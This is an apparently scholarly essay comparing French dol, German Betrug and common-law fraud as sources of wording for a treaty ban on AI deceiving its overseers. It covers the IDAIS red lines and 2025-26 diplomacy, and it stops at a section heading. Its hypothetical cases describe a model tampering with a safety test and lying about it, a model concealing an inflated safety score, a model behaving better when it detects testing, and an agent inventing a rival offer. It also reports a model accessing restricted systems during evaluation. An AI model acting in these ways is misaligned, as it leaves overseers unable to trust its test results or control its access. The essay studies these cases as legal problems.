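# French, German and common-law fraud as models for a treaty ban on AI deception

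## What a treaty ban on AI deception would have to define

A treaty ban on AI deception would be an agreement among states to forbid AI systems that mislead the people responsible for checking them. No such treaty exists. The proposal is part of a wider discussion of "red lines", meaning uses or behaviours of AI that states would agree to prohibit outright. A court could recognise some of these fairly easily, such as a system copying itself to another computer. Deception is harder to establish because it depends on what somebody came to believe, and why. Courts have dealt with that problem for centuries in fraud cases, and French, German and English courts resolve it differently.

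In the broadest sense, AI deception means that an AI system causes a person, or another system that checks it, to be wrong about a fact. Whether somebody must also have intended the error is disputed. For a treaty, the most important errors are those of the developers, evaluators and regulators who decide what the system may do. They learn whether a system is dangerous largely by testing and questioning it. If the system can mislead them during those tests, every other rule that relies on the results becomes unreliable.

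### The red line of March 2024

An early wording came from the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists. The second meeting took place in Beijing on 10 and 11 March 2024, and 24 experts signed the resulting statement, according to the newsletter AI Safety in China. They included Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, all winners of the Turing Award in computing, and Fu Ying, a former Chinese vice-minister of foreign affairs.

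IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists five red lines. Four concern dangerous acts or abilities of an AI system: copying or improving itself without human approval, unduly increasing its own power, substantially helping people design weapons of mass destruction, and autonomously carrying out seriously harmful cyberattacks. Under the fifth, which concerns deception, no system should be able to "consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely or able it is to cross any of the other four.

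This is narrower than it first looks. The misunderstanding has to be about one of the four listed dangers, so a system that misled its developer about its error rate in medical advice, for example, would not cross the line. Only designers and regulators count as victims, not customers, trading partners or the public. It is unclear whether an outside evaluator hired by the developer would count.

Within those limits, the sentence leaves much open, including whether a system that says nothing can "cause" a misunderstanding. If a developer already holds a false belief and the system merely fails to correct it, the belief has another cause. Lawyers usually address this problem by asking whether the silent party had a duty to speak, but the statement creates no such duty.

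The statement also doesn't mention intent. Read literally, it covers a system whose outputs are so confusing that regulators regularly misjudge it, even though no person or machine meant to mislead them. Lawyers would call this an effect-based definition, because it depends on the result of conduct, whatever anyone intended. The signatories may have wanted this, since a misled regulator is in the same position whether or not the system had anything resembling a purpose. But it would be unusual in a criminal code, where "deception" normally implies that someone knew the truth.

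The red line also does not require harm. The overseer need not act on the mistake, and nobody need lose money or suffer injury. This is sensible for a rule meant to prevent catastrophes, because waiting for the damage would defeat its purpose. However, it makes the red line different from fraud rules that protect property and depend on what the victim lost.

The word "consistently" could refer to frequency or to reliable ability. If it refers to frequency, a model that misleads its evaluators in one test out of a hundred might escape the ban, because few people would call a rate of one per cent consistent. Yet that rate would produce about ten false results in a thousand tests, and a single one could decide whether a regulator grants a licence. If it refers to ability, a model would breach the ban if it succeeded nine times in ten when evaluators instructed it to mislead them, even if it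 had never misled anyone outside the laboratory. The words "should be able to" favour this second reading. Fraud law does not help to define either reading, because fraud can consist of a single lie and always requires more than the ability to lie.

The signatories were scientists and policy experts issuing a call to action, so it would be unfair to judge their text as if it were a statute. They asked for methods to make the lines testable. They also placed the burden of proof on developers, who would have to show convincingly that their systems will not cross the lines, for example through rigorous testing or mathematical proof. A later statement, IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as a Global Public Good*, says that frontier developers (those building the most advanced models) must show this to their domestic authorities. Licensing works the same way, since an applicant who cannot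 demonstrate safety gets no permission. In a criminal trial, however, the prosecution must prove guilt, so wording that is tolerable in a licensing rule may be far too loose for a criminal offence.

### Where the negotiations stand

The *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, launched at the UN General Assembly in September 2025, urges governments to agree on "clear and verifiable red lines", with robust enforcement mechanisms, by the end of 2026. It asserts that some advanced systems have already behaved deceptively, but it neither defines deceptive behaviour nor lists the lines that governments should draw. Requiring verifiable lines favours definitions based on false statements over those based on intent, because an inspector can check a stored conversation for a false statement much more easily than establish what a system, or the company behind it, intended.

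Later work has not settled on one meaning of the term. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks Athens 2025 Report* (2026), the record of a workshop, treats deception as one means of manipulating large populations or decision-makers, alongside persuasion and personalised targeting. Its specific proposals gathered support in discussion but not full consensus. The Beijing statement, by contrast, is concerned with systems that deceive their overseers about how dangerous they are. The World Economic Forum (2025) draws a related distinction between red lines for harmful uses of AI by people and red lines for harmful behaviour by AI systems acting autonomously. Ordinary fraud law already covers harmful uses such as a swindler's use of a chatbot to write false investment offers. Autonomous behaviour is harder to address in a treaty, because there may be no human liar.

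With less than a month of 2026 left, governments have not reached the agreement that the Global Call asked for. Some of the campaign's effort has shifted to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. In September 2026, the *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) from CeSIA, The Future Society and AI Safety Connect referred to the Global Call and urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement.

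There is more activity at the United Nations, but little of it concerns prohibitions. Arete News' *U.N. rights chief pushes AI ‘red lines’* (2026) reported that Volker Türk, the UN human rights chief, called early in September for common safety limits and independent verification. Later that month, the leaders of 21 countries and the European Commission asked for mandatory testing of frontier AI and suggested a possible international oversight body, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call*. Mandatory testing would make a definition of deception more urgent, because a licence that depends on a test is only as reliable as the test.

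On 23 November 2026, at the close of a summit on AI safety in Barbados, UN Secretary-General António Guterres urged member states to develop within a year a multilateral framework for managing AI risks, with independent oversight. Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026) adds that he wanted more openness about serious incidents and near misses. Such a framework could include a ban on deceiving overseers, or it could contain only reporting duties and shared test methods.

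The United States is the main obstacle to any binding global agreement. President Donald Trump told the UN General Assembly in September that the country "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI (Xinhua, *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly*, 2026). China wants the UN to be the main channel for AI governance and is also willing to keep talking to Washington (Xinhua, *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue*, 2026).

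The American and Chinese governments nonetheless held a first dialogue on AI within their trade consultations in September 2026, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). During President Xi Jinping's state visit to Washington the same month, they agreed on a regular dialogue and a channel for alerting each other to incidents. They did not agree on what to call the subject. The American announcement uses the terms "super intelligence" and "SI incidents", while the Chinese one uses AI and "AI incidents", as quoted in ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026). In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the dialogue would also cover the testing of advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

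Shortly before their leaders met again, the United States and China had still not settled what would count as an incident. EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026) found no public statement of what either side must report, who would staff the channel or what should follow an alert. The article also mentions a June 2026 event in which an OpenAI model, during internal training and evaluation, entered non-public parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service. A government might report an event like that. But a case in which a model misled its developer about a safety test, with no effect outside the company, might never come up unless the two sides had agreed beforehand that deceiving overseers is itself an incident.

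Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xi called for coordination against AI safety risks and said that AI must always remain under human control, according to Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026). Trump said afterwards that both men favoured at least minimal guardrails. When a reporter asked what "minimal" meant, he replied that they had not gone into definitions, according to *Trump* (2026), an item in the Danish newspaper B.T. that draws on Reuters. The most concrete result came a day later, when Bessent said both leaders had agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI. AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026) identifies the G20 summit in Miami in mid-December as the next opportunity.

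None of this amounts to a negotiation over deception. Chatham House's *Breaking the deadlock on AI governance* (2026) argues that rapid progress may become politically possible only after a crisis. If so, that strengthens the case for working out definitions early, because diplomats who draft in a hurry tend to use whatever wording is already available.

### The legal terms

Fraud law is the obvious source of wording for a treaty ban, but using it requires distinguishing between criminal, private and administrative law. Criminal law covers conduct that the state prosecutes and punishes. It requires strong proof, and the legislature must define an offence in advance, clearly enough for people to know what is forbidden. Private law covers disputes between people or companies, in which the deceived party brings the case, typically to escape from a contract or obtain compensation. A single lie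 can lead to both a prosecution and a private claim, and the two courts may apply different definitions to it. Licences fall under administrative law, which allows an authority to refuse or withdraw them.

The term "civil law" can mean either private law, as opposed to criminal law, or a family of legal systems. Below, "civil-law system" always has the second meaning. Civil-law systems, such as those of France, Germany and China, are based on codes, so a judge starts from an article of the code and works out what it covers. In common-law systems, such as those of England, the United States and India, earlier judgments bind later courts. Judges in these systems developed many of the basic concepts of fraud case by case, although legislatures have since put much of that law into statutes.

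This matters because treaties on crime and regulation usually require each state to create the prohibition in its own law, which its prosecutors, regulators and judges then interpret as their legal training has taught them. The two countries whose agreement would matter most are the United States, which has a common-law system, and China, which has a codified one. If "deception" requires a financial loss in one country but not the other, they will have accepted different obligations under the same wording.

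French, German and common-law definitions of fraud share largely the same five elements: misleading conduct, the deceiver's state of mind, a resulting false belief, a decision based on that belief, and a resulting loss. For example, a used-car seller winds back the odometer, knowing that the new reading is false. The buyer believes the car has fewer miles on it than it does, decides to buy it because of that belief, and loses money because she pays more than it is worth.

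Legal systems disagree about which links in the chain are necessary and how strictly to read each one. Some rules require all of them. Others apply once a person has lied dishonestly, even if nobody believed the lie, or once a lie has led someone into a contract, even at a fair price. The Beijing red line requires only that the system be able to cause a false belief. It does not require a particular kind of conduct or state of mind, a decision, or a loss.

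### Four test cases

Four hypothetical cases illustrate the differences. In each case, no human instructed the AI system to mislead anyone.

In the false-answer case, a model has altered the result of a safety test. When the developer asks whether it did so, the model answers no. The developer believes the answer and therefore approves the model's release.

In the silence case, a model detects an error that inflates its own safety score. Nobody asks about the score, and the model neither lies nor mentions the error. The developer then releases the model.

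In the changed-conduct case, a model behaves better whenever it detects that it is being tested, but it makes no statement about itself. A regulator sees the good behaviour, assumes it is typical and grants a licence.

The case involving money is the closest to ordinary fraud. A company uses an AI agent, a system that carries out tasks on its own, to buy goods that a seller has listed at $100,000. The agent invents a cheaper offer from a rival supplier, and the seller lowers the price to $90,000.

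| Case | Misleading conduct | State of mind | False belief | Decision | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False answer | A false denial | The model's records show the alteration | The test result is genuine | The developer approves release | None so far |
| Silence | Only a failure to speak | The model noticed the error | The safety score is right | The developer releases the model | None so far |
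| Changed conduct | Better behaviour during tests | The model recognised the test | The tested behaviour is typical | The regulator grants a licence | None so far |
| Money | An invented rival offer | The agent had no such offer | A competitor is cheaper | The seller cuts the price | $10,000 below the list price |

Saying that a model "notices" an error or "recognises" a test is shorthand for saying that something a court could examine, such as the reasoning the model wrote out before answering, refers to the error or identifies the situation as a test. Whether this amounts to knowledge in the legal sense, and whose knowledge it would be, are separate questions. No court in these countries can put a model on trial, so a rule of attribution, which treats one actor's act or knowledge as another's, would have to specify who answers for the model.

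The false-answer and silence cases raise a further problem that the used-car case does not. The developer is both the victim and the company that built and runs the deceiving system, and in law a company ordinarily cannot defraud itself. A treaty meant to protect developers from their own models would have to treat the developer and the system as separate for this purpose, or else define the wrong in terms of the people the released system puts at risk. The changed-conduct case is easier in this respect because the regulator and the developer are different bodies.

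The Beijing wording covers fewer of these cases than one might expect. It fits changed conduct best, because the conduct is repeated and misleads a regulator, so the wording applies if the tests measured one of the four listed dangers. A single false answer may not count as "consistent". Silence is covered only if an omission can cause a misunderstanding. The wording does not cover the money case, because the seller is neither a designer nor a regulator, although this is the case a fraud lawyer would recognise at once as fraud.

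AI researchers take the danger behind these cases seriously. Geoffrey Hinton and scientists from China and other countries met in Shanghai in July 2025 to address the risks of AI deception, according to IDAIS's *Bringing together senior scientists from around the world*.

The Medicare episode of June 2026 suggests how the false-answer case could begin. OpenAI said that its model had entered the restricted parts of the service during an internal exercise, and it reported no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records. The EconoTimes account describes unauthorised access and mentions no deception. But a developer investigating such an event may well question the model about it, and a false denial would be the first link in the chain.

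## French law: fraud by lies or deliberate silence

French contract law treats a lie and a deliberate silence as the same wrong, called dol, or fraud. A person who agreed to a contract because of dol can ask a court to annul the contract. Dol requires four of the five elements that definitions of fraud tend to share: misleading conduct, a guilty state of mind, a false belief and a decision. It does not require the fifth, loss. That makes it an attractive model for a ban on deceiving overseers, since an overseer can approve a dangerous system without losing any money. But dol protects only people entering into a contract.

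### How silence became fraud

Article 1116 of the Civil Code of 1804, reproduced in Criminocorpus' *Code civil* (2024), made dol (fraud) a ground for annulling an agreement when one party had used "manœuvres", meaning schemes or tricks, without which the other clearly would not have contracted. The Code did not mention silence. Courts could not presume dol, so the party alleging it had to prove it.

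The word "scheme" suggests an action, such as forging a document or staging a scene. Read literally, the article left a seller free to keep quiet about a leaking roof. The drafters relied on the work of Robert-Joseph Pothier, an eighteenth-century jurist who thought that hiding a fact from the other party was a matter for conscience, not the courts. *Dol par réticence et obligation de renseignement* (Ginoux, 2024) dates the full acceptance of silence as dol to 1958.

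Most modern French textbooks give the same account, but Denizot-Libreros (2014), in *Tendencias francesas en materia de dolo*, considers it an illusion of hindsight. Nineteenth-century courts repeated that silence alone was not dol, yet they found dol where the circumstances made the silence dishonest. In a well-known case of 1874, the seller of a defective mare knew the animal well because he had already sold it three times, but he did not tell the new buyer about its defects. The ruling of 15 January 1971, which commentators have presented as the first to punish silence by itself, also involved lies, and the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, referred to the particular circumstances.

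If Denizot-Libreros is right, French judges have never punished silence as such, but have looked for a reason why this person, in this situation, should have spoken. The jurist Marcel Planiol gave one such reason in 1893 when he argued that honesty requires disclosure if only one party can know a fact and the other can neither guess nor verify it. Some of what happens inside an AI model during a test fits that description, although a developer who can read the model's written reasoning can verify part of it.

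Some French authors still object that silence differs from ordinary dol, because a scheme creates a false belief whereas silence only leaves an existing one in place. The word "cause" in the Beijing red line raises the same difficulty. Denizot-Libreros answers that, in the case of the mare, a lie about its health would have left the buyer with the same false belief as the silence did.

The relationship between the parties can create a duty to speak, as in the Vilgrain ruling of 27 February 1996. A shareholder asked Bernard Vilgrain, the company's president, to find a buyer for her shares. According to Quimbee's *Vilgrain*, he negotiated a possible sale to a third party at no less than 7,000 francs a share, did not tell her, and sold her shares to members of his own family for 3,000. The Cour de cassation ruled against him. Lettre Creda-sociétés' *L'obligation de loyauté du gérant de SARL*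 (2026) traces the duty of loyalty of French company directors to this decision.

A 2016 ruling narrowed the duty to something close to Planiol's test. According to Soulier Avocats' *L'obligation de loyauté du dirigeant en matière de cession d'actions*, a director who buys out a shareholder has to reveal only what nobody else could know, and the shareholder must find out about the market and the state of the company without help.

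### The exception for estimates of value

The court was less generous to people who sell to an ordinary buyer. In 1986 a Mrs Boucher sold fifty photographs by Baldus at auction for 1,000 francs each. Three years later she tracked down the buyer and sold him another 85 at the same price, which she set herself. She did not know that Baldus was a famous photographer, but the buyer did, and he had already resold photographs from the first batch for far more. The court of appeal in Versailles ordered him to pay her 1,915,000 francs on top of the 85,000 he had already paid.

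On 3 May 2000 the Cour de cassation quashed that judgment, holding that the buyer had no duty to inform her. The University of Texas's English translation of the ruling, *M. Colin v. Mme Boucher*, adds that legal writers found the ruling hard to reconcile with another decision later that year. In that decision, the court found dol by a buyer of land who had not told the seller how rich the subsoil was. One explanation is that the photographs case concerned only the market price, while the land case concerned a quality of the land itself.

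In January 2007, in case 06-10.442, the Cour de cassation applied the Baldus rule to a professional buyer. A property dealer had obtained promises of sale from a former farmer, now a labourer, whose wife was wholly unable to work. The dealer knew what the house was worth and did not tell the seller. The court of appeal annulled the promises, but the Cour de cassation quashed its judgment, holding that even a professional buyer has no duty to tell the seller what the property is worth.

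Mazeaud (2007), in *Réticence de l'acquéreur sur la valeur du bien vendu*, thought the result unjust. Mrs Boucher had at least named her own price, whereas here the dealer had helped to set it. The two men had also made two earlier sales, so the seller had some reason to trust him. Mazeaud pointed out that the ruling created two rules for dol. Any decisive mistake, even about value, is enough for annulment if a lie or a scheme caused it, but after a silence it also matters what the mistake was about.

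Article 1137 replaced Article 1116 when the government rewrote the law of contract in February 2016. Mahdy's *Anglais Juridique I* (2021), a Sorbonne course reader, reprints the English translation commissioned by the French justice ministry. The article now defines fraud as obtaining the other party's consent "by scheming or lies". Under its second paragraph, fraud also includes the "intentional concealment" of information that the silent party knows to be decisive for the other.

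That version did not exempt silence about value, so Mrs Boucher might have won under it. A 2018 law added the exemption in a third paragraph, under which a party does not commit dol by keeping its own estimate of the value of the performance from the other party. Brena and Lacombe's *Droit des obligations I* (2024), a collection of statutes and rulings for law students, includes the paragraph.

The exception covers only silence about an estimate. It does not excuse lies and, on the reasoning of the subsoil case, it does not protect silence about the facts behind the estimate. A developer selling access to a model could keep quiet about its belief that the customer was overpaying, but it could not use the exception to hide a failed safety test.

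### What the deceived party has to prove

The conduct can be a scheme, a lie or a concealment, and often combines them. In a case the Cour de cassation decided in March 2016, a family sold its engineering company after sharply raising the company's prices, which made recent results look better than they were. The family also hid the foreseeable collapse of sales to at least two of the company's main customers. Under the current text, a lie is enough, even without forged papers or accomplices.

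Intent is harder to prove. A manager at Cap Gemini and his wife borrowed money from a bank to buy 20,000 warrants, which gave him the right to buy shares in the company at 80 francs. The bank also sold him a hedge that protected him if the price fell, in return for any gains above 290.13 francs. By January 2000 the shares stood at over 1,500 francs. The couple alleged that the bank had kept quiet about other hedges that would have left them more of the profit. The Cour de cassation rejected their claim on 28 June 2005. Even if the bank had breached a duty to inform them, dol also required its silence to be intentional and to have caused a decisive mistake. The couple had not alleged that the bank knowingly withheld the information to mislead them.

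A mistake is decisive under Article 1130 if, without it, the party "would not have contracted or would have contracted on substantially different terms". The judge decides this by considering the actual person and the circumstances, so the same omission can be dol towards one buyer but not another. In a case decided in June 2008, shareholders in a failing property company had sold their shares mostly to people who knew little about business. One buyer had business experience but still won, because he did not know that partners in that type of company have unlimited liability for its debts, and he had trusted the seller's account of its prospects. An AI developer with technical expertise could therefore still be protected if it did not know the particular fact that mattered.

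Before the reform, French lawyers disagreed about deception that affected only the price. The traditional view was that a buyer who would have bought anyway, for less, could claim compensation but could not undo the sale. Théron (2006), in *Le dol incident, source de nullité*, discusses a ruling of 22 June 2005 that rejected this view. The seller of a high-rise had hidden the building's true status under the special safety rules for high-rises and the real cost of complying with them. The court allowed the buyer to undo the sale, although the buyer would "at the very least" have accepted a lower price. Théron approved because a sale at a different price is a different contract. The words "substantially different terms" in Article 1130 now support the same conclusion.

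Neither Article 1130 nor Article 1137 mentions a financial loss. Théron explains that annulment does not depend on one because it corrects a defective consent and also punishes the disloyal party by taking away what they gained from the deception. A buyer who was deceived into buying something she would not otherwise have bought can therefore have the contract annulled even if she paid a fair price. If she wants damages as well, she must show the loss the fraud caused her.

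The victim's carelessness is no defence. In a case from February 2001, a professional bought a hotel that was operating without an opening permit and in breach of safety rules. Basic checks would have revealed this, and the court of appeal dismissed his claim because it considered his mistake inexcusable. The Cour de cassation quashed that judgment, holding that deliberate silence always makes the resulting mistake excusable. Article 1139 now extends the rule to every form of dol, and applies even if the mistake concerned only value or a party's private motive. Such a rule would help an overseer, because a developer accused of hiding a test failure could not reply that the regulator should have run a better test.

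### Deliberate silence and the duty to inform

Article 1112-1 of the Civil Code imposes a duty to disclose that is separate from the rules on fraud. A party who knows information that is decisive for the other's consent must disclose it if the other legitimately does not know it or relies on that party. The information must relate directly and necessarily to the content of the contract or the status of the parties, and the duty does not cover the value of the performance. A party who breaches this duty is liable even without intending to mislead, but the contract can be annulled only if the conditions for dol or another defect of consent are also met.

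A case about the sale of a pharmacy shows how much the choice of claim matters. The seller had promoted an employee to pharmacy technician without checking her diplomas, and did not tell the buyer. The buyer said that if it had known, it would still have bought the business but would have negotiated for the seller to pay the cost of dismissing her. It sued for damages, relying only on dol. On 7 June 2011 the Cour de cassation rejected the claim because the seller had not intended to deceive the buyer and the undisclosed information was not decisive.

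Cartier-Frénois (2011), in *Le défaut d'information, une faute non dolosive*, agreed that there was no dol, because the seller had been at fault but had not set out to deceive anyone. But Cartier-Frénois considered the information decisive, because it would have changed the terms. Article 1130 has since given that view a basis in the code. Most earlier rulings had required the victim to prove an intention to deceive, but one from May 2008 treated a breach of the duty to inform as deliberate silence without that proof. Cartier-Frénois thought the buyer would probably have won under the ordinary rules on liability for fault, which require only a fault, a loss and a causal link between them.

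Quebec, whose civil code descends from the French one, has the same two rules and a similar risk of confusing them. In the leading Quebec case, the public utility Hydro-Québec commissioned a soil study for a building project and did not pass on the unfavourable results. The excavation subcontractor went bankrupt in 1980 and received the study from an anonymous source in 1983. In 1992 the Supreme Court of Canada held that Hydro-Québec had breached a general duty to inform. The duty applies when one party knows a decisive fact, or a court may presume that it does, and the other party either cannot discover the fact or legitimately relies on the first to disclose it.

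As Ginoux argues, presumed knowledge is not enough for deliberate silence, because nobody can intentionally withhold information they do not have. A judge may infer actual knowledge from strong circumstantial evidence, but may not attribute it to an expert just because they ought to have known. Many Quebec courts and scholars expect victims of deliberate silence, but generally not victims of lies, to have made reasonable inquiries. Ginoux considers the difference unjustified, since both wrongs are intentional. In France, Article 1139 settles the point in the victim's favour.

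For AI, the main difference is the evidence required. A rule on deliberate silence would require proof that somebody knew about a defect, understood its importance and chose to hide it, while a duty to inform could apply whenever the developer had the relevant test result. Article 1112-1 also divides the burden of proof in a way that would suit a regulator. The complaining party must show that the other party owed it the information, and the other party must then show that it provided the information.

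### Fraud by somebody other than the contracting party

Businesses usually negotiate through other people, so Article 1138 extends dol to deception by a party's representative, someone managing its affairs, its employee, someone who promised that the party would agree, or a third party colluding with it. In each case the victim can annul the contract even if the other party did not personally lie.

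An AI system does not fit easily into any of these categories. The article's categories presuppose a person, and French law does not recognise an AI system as one. An AI purchasing agent may do the work of a representative or an employee without having the legal status of either. Collusion requires an understanding between two parties, and there is none if the company did not know what its system was doing.

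A court could instead treat the system as a tool, like a letter or a recorded message, so that its false statement becomes the company's own under Article 1137. The victim would still have to prove intent. If no one at the company knew that the statement was false, that would require a rule treating the system's records as the company's knowledge. The victim's case would be easier if the company had kept using the system after seeing it invent facts.

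### The criminal offence

French criminal law defines deception much more narrowly. Article 313-1 of the Penal Code defines escroquerie, the main fraud offence, as deceiving a person by using a false name or status, abusing a genuine status, or using fraudulent schemes. The deception must lead that person to hand over money or property, provide a service, or accept or release an obligation, to their own detriment or somebody else's. The maximum penalty is five years in prison and a fine of €375,000.

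A bare lie is generally not enough for escroquerie, unless it is about the speaker's name or status. The courts look for something outside the lie that makes it more believable, such as a forged document, a staged scene or confirmation from a third person. Silence alone is not a scheme either. Mrs Boucher had also filed a criminal complaint for escroquerie against the buyer of her photographs, and the investigation ended without a trial.

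If a treaty required states to punish AI deception as a crime, France could not rely on dol to meet its obligation. Unless France created a new offence, the treaty would cover only elaborate deceptions there. The existing offence might not cover a model's false denial that a safety test had been altered, which is among the simplest ways a model could mislead a developer.

### China's rule on concealment

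Chinese civil law has a rule closer to dol than to escroquerie. Article 148 of the Chinese Civil Code lets a party ask a court or arbitration body to revoke a transaction if another's fraud led it to act against its true intention. Article 21 of the Supreme People's Court's 2022 interpretation of the code's general provisions defines fraud as intentionally giving false information or, for someone with a duty to inform, intentionally concealing the truth. The other party must have acted on the resulting mistake. As in France, the definition does not mention financial loss.

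French and Chinese law differ mainly in the role they give to a duty to disclose. Under Article 1137 of the French code, liability for silence depends on whether the silent party knew that the information was decisive, and the article does not mention a prior duty to disclose it. The gap may be smaller in practice, because the Cour de cassation decided the Baldus case on whether the buyer had such a duty. Still, a treaty that banned "concealment" without creating a duty to disclose could cover more in a French court than in a Chinese one. Writing the duty into the treaty would remove much of that difference.

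### The four cases under French law

Of the four hypothetical cases, only the invented rival offer fits dol without changing the parties. The company and the seller made a contract, and a lie persuaded the seller to accept $90,000 instead of $100,000. The seller would have to show that losing a tenth of the price makes the terms "substantially different", which seems likely, though the judge would decide. It does not matter that the lie concerned the market and not the goods, or that the seller could have telephoned the rival. The value exception does not protect the company, because its agent lied and did not merely keep an estimate private. It is uncertain whether the agent's lie counts as the company's. The invented offer would probably be a bare lie and so not escroquerie, but a forged quotation from the rival could turn it into a fraudulent scheme.

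In the false-answer case, the misleading conduct is just as clear, and it led the developer to approve the release. But Article 1137 concerns a contracting party who obtains the other party's consent to a contract. The developer has no contract with its model, and approving a release is not consent to one.

Dol could apply later if the developer sold access to the model and passed the false test result on to a customer. If the developer had believed the result, it would not have deceived the customer intentionally, and the customer would have to rely on mistake, a separate ground for annulment under Article 1132 that requires no intent to deceive. In a 1978 case, the sellers of a painting that an expert had attributed to the school of the Carracci asked for annulment of the sale after the French national museums presented it as an original Poussin. The Cour de cassation told the lower court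 to consider whether the sellers' mistaken conviction that it could not be a Poussin had undermined their consent.

The doctrine of mistake is thus close to an effect-based definition of deception, but it protects victims less than fraud does. The mistake must concern an essential quality of what the parties agreed to exchange, and a court can reject the claim if the mistake was inexcusable. A victim's carelessness may therefore defeat a claim of mistake, although French law excuses it when someone meant to deceive them. If a treaty dropped the requirement of intent, its drafters would have to decide whether a developer or regulator that tested a system badly could still rely on the ban.

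The silence case shows the strength of the French rule. The inflated safety score is a fact, the model's records show that it detected the error, and Article 1137 treats deliberate concealment as seriously as a lie, even if nobody asked about the score. But an entry noting the error would not be enough, because a court following the Cap Gemini ruling would look for evidence that the model left the error out intentionally and in order to cause the mistaken decision. Reasoning in which the model linked the corrected score to a likely refusal of release, and omitted the error from its report for that reason, would be much stronger evidence. Even then, dol would not apply between the model and the developer, because they have no contract.

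A dispute over a Paris flat above a bar closely resembles the changed-conduct case. Whenever the buyer came to view the flat, the sellers' daughters texted the bar's manager asking for quieter music. The buyer later sued for dol. The court of appeal dismissed his claim because he had received the minutes of a residents' meeting that mentioned the noise. In April 2015 the Cour de cassation quashed that judgment because the minutes described the situation eighteen months before the sale, and the lower court had not considered whether he would have bought the flat without the scheme.

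He lost when the case returned to the court of appeal. The court found that he had chosen a flat above an obviously noisy pub in a lively area, with written warning of the residents' complaints, and had not proved that the quiet viewings determined his decision. The Cour de cassation accepted this in December 2017. Good behaviour during an inspection can therefore be a scheme even if nobody makes a false statement, but the victim must still prove that it determined their decision. A regulator would find this easier to prove if it had recorded beforehand which test results it required for a licence.

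However, a licence is an administrative decision, not a contract, so the regulator could not use Article 1137. It would instead rely on Article L. 241-2 of the code governing relations between the public and the administration, under which an authority may at any time withdraw a decision obtained by fraud. The regulator would still have to establish fraud, even if the licence holder did not know that its model behaved differently under test.

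## German law: fraud that needs a mistaken victim and a financial loss

German criminal law treats fraud as an offence against people's assets. Under section 263 of the Criminal Code, a person commits fraud (Betrug) by deceiving somebody, with the aim of making an unlawful gain, into a decision that costs that person or somebody else money. A lie that costs nobody money is not fraud, whatever other harm it does. Section 263 therefore fits badly with a ban on deceiving overseers, who usually grant permission rather than hand over money. But it sets out separate steps between a lie and its consequences, and drafters could borrow some of them without requiring a financial loss.

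The maximum penalty for fraud is five years in prison, or ten in especially serious cases, according to the English translation of the code on juris, a German legal database. Attempted fraud is also a crime. Hefendehl (2018) reports in *Vorlesung Strafrecht Besonderer Teil*, a set of lecture notes from Freiburg, that police recorded 910,352 cases of fraud in 2017, nearly 16 per cent of all recorded crime. Lawyers consider the code's section on fraud badly worded and work through a list instead: deception, induced error, disposition, financial loss and intent. The deception must cause the error, which must cause the disposition, which must cause the loss.

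### What counts as deception

The deception must concern a fact, meaning a past or present event or condition that someone could prove. "This is a van Gogh" states a fact, whereas "I find this picture beautiful" expresses an opinion. A model's denial that it altered a test result clearly concerns a fact. A claim that a model is safe is harder to classify, because it combines test results with a prediction.

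*Vorlesung Wirtschaftssteuerung durch Strafrecht I* (Hefendehl 2024) discusses a similar problem from the financial crisis. Rating agencies gave good ratings to bundles of loans, sometimes despite knowing better. A rating is an opinion about whether borrowers will pay, but an agency that issues one also implies that it applied its method properly and used the information it received. A court can check whether that is true. Evaluators who rate a model's risk as low in a safety report would likewise imply that they ran the tests they describe and did not leave out bad results.

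Facts include a person's state of mind, such as a customer's intention to pay. German courts have even treated supernatural powers as facts, because they consider it enough that the deceiver gave the victim the impression that the powers existed. Some scholars disagree and accept only facts that can in principle be proved. On the courts' view, a model's claim to have a certain goal could be a statement of fact even if nobody can find that goal inside the model. The prosecution would still have to show that the claim was false.

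A person can deceive expressly, by implication or by omission. What conduct implies depends on how people in that kind of business ordinarily understand it, not on what the person meant. A customer who silently accepts too much change does not imply that the money is hers. A seller who names a price does not usually imply that the goods are worth that much, unless a fixed list price exists or the seller supports the price with specific false claims.

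In the best-known case on implied deception, a man paid the referee Robert Hoyzer to manipulate football matches and then bet on them with a state betting company. He did not mention the manipulation, but the Federal Court of Justice (BGH), Germany's highest criminal and civil court, held that anyone placing a bet implies that they have not fixed the match. Critics replied that a betting company cannot infer anything about honesty from an anonymous, routine transaction. Betting companies have since made customers confirm that they have not interfered, so a cheat now has to lie explicitly. A licensing authority could require a similar declaration from AI developers.

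Legal rules also affect what conduct implies. In the "ping call" cases, a computer let mobile phones ring once so that their owners would call back an expensive number. Hefendehl argues that a number on the display implies that calling it back costs no more than usual, because German law forbids callers to transmit premium-rate numbers as their caller ID. If a law prohibited developers from submitting models that behave differently during tests, submitting a model for a licence would imply that its behaviour in tests was typical.

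Even true statements can deceive. The BGH found deception where a sender had made an offer to print a death notice look like a bill for one that had already appeared, although careful readers could have seen that it was an offer. The court relied on the sender's purpose, but Hefendehl objects that deception and intent are separate elements and that the deception must exist objectively. If he is right, a court can find conduct deceptive before it asks whether anyone intended to mislead, which is useful when the conduct comes from a machine.

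German criminal law is much more lenient towards silence than French dol. Under section 13 of the criminal code, an omission counts only if the silent person had a special legal duty to prevent the harm. A statute can create such a duty, as it does for recipients of social benefits. The courts also used to derive one from the duty of good faith between contracting parties, but critics objected that good faith was too vague a basis for a crime. The courts now require a special relationship of trust or a close and lasting business relationship. An investment adviser usually has a duty to inform a client who relies on the adviser's expertise, but a bank customer who notices a mistaken credit to an ordinary current account does not have to tell the bank.

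### Victims who doubt and victims who never think about it

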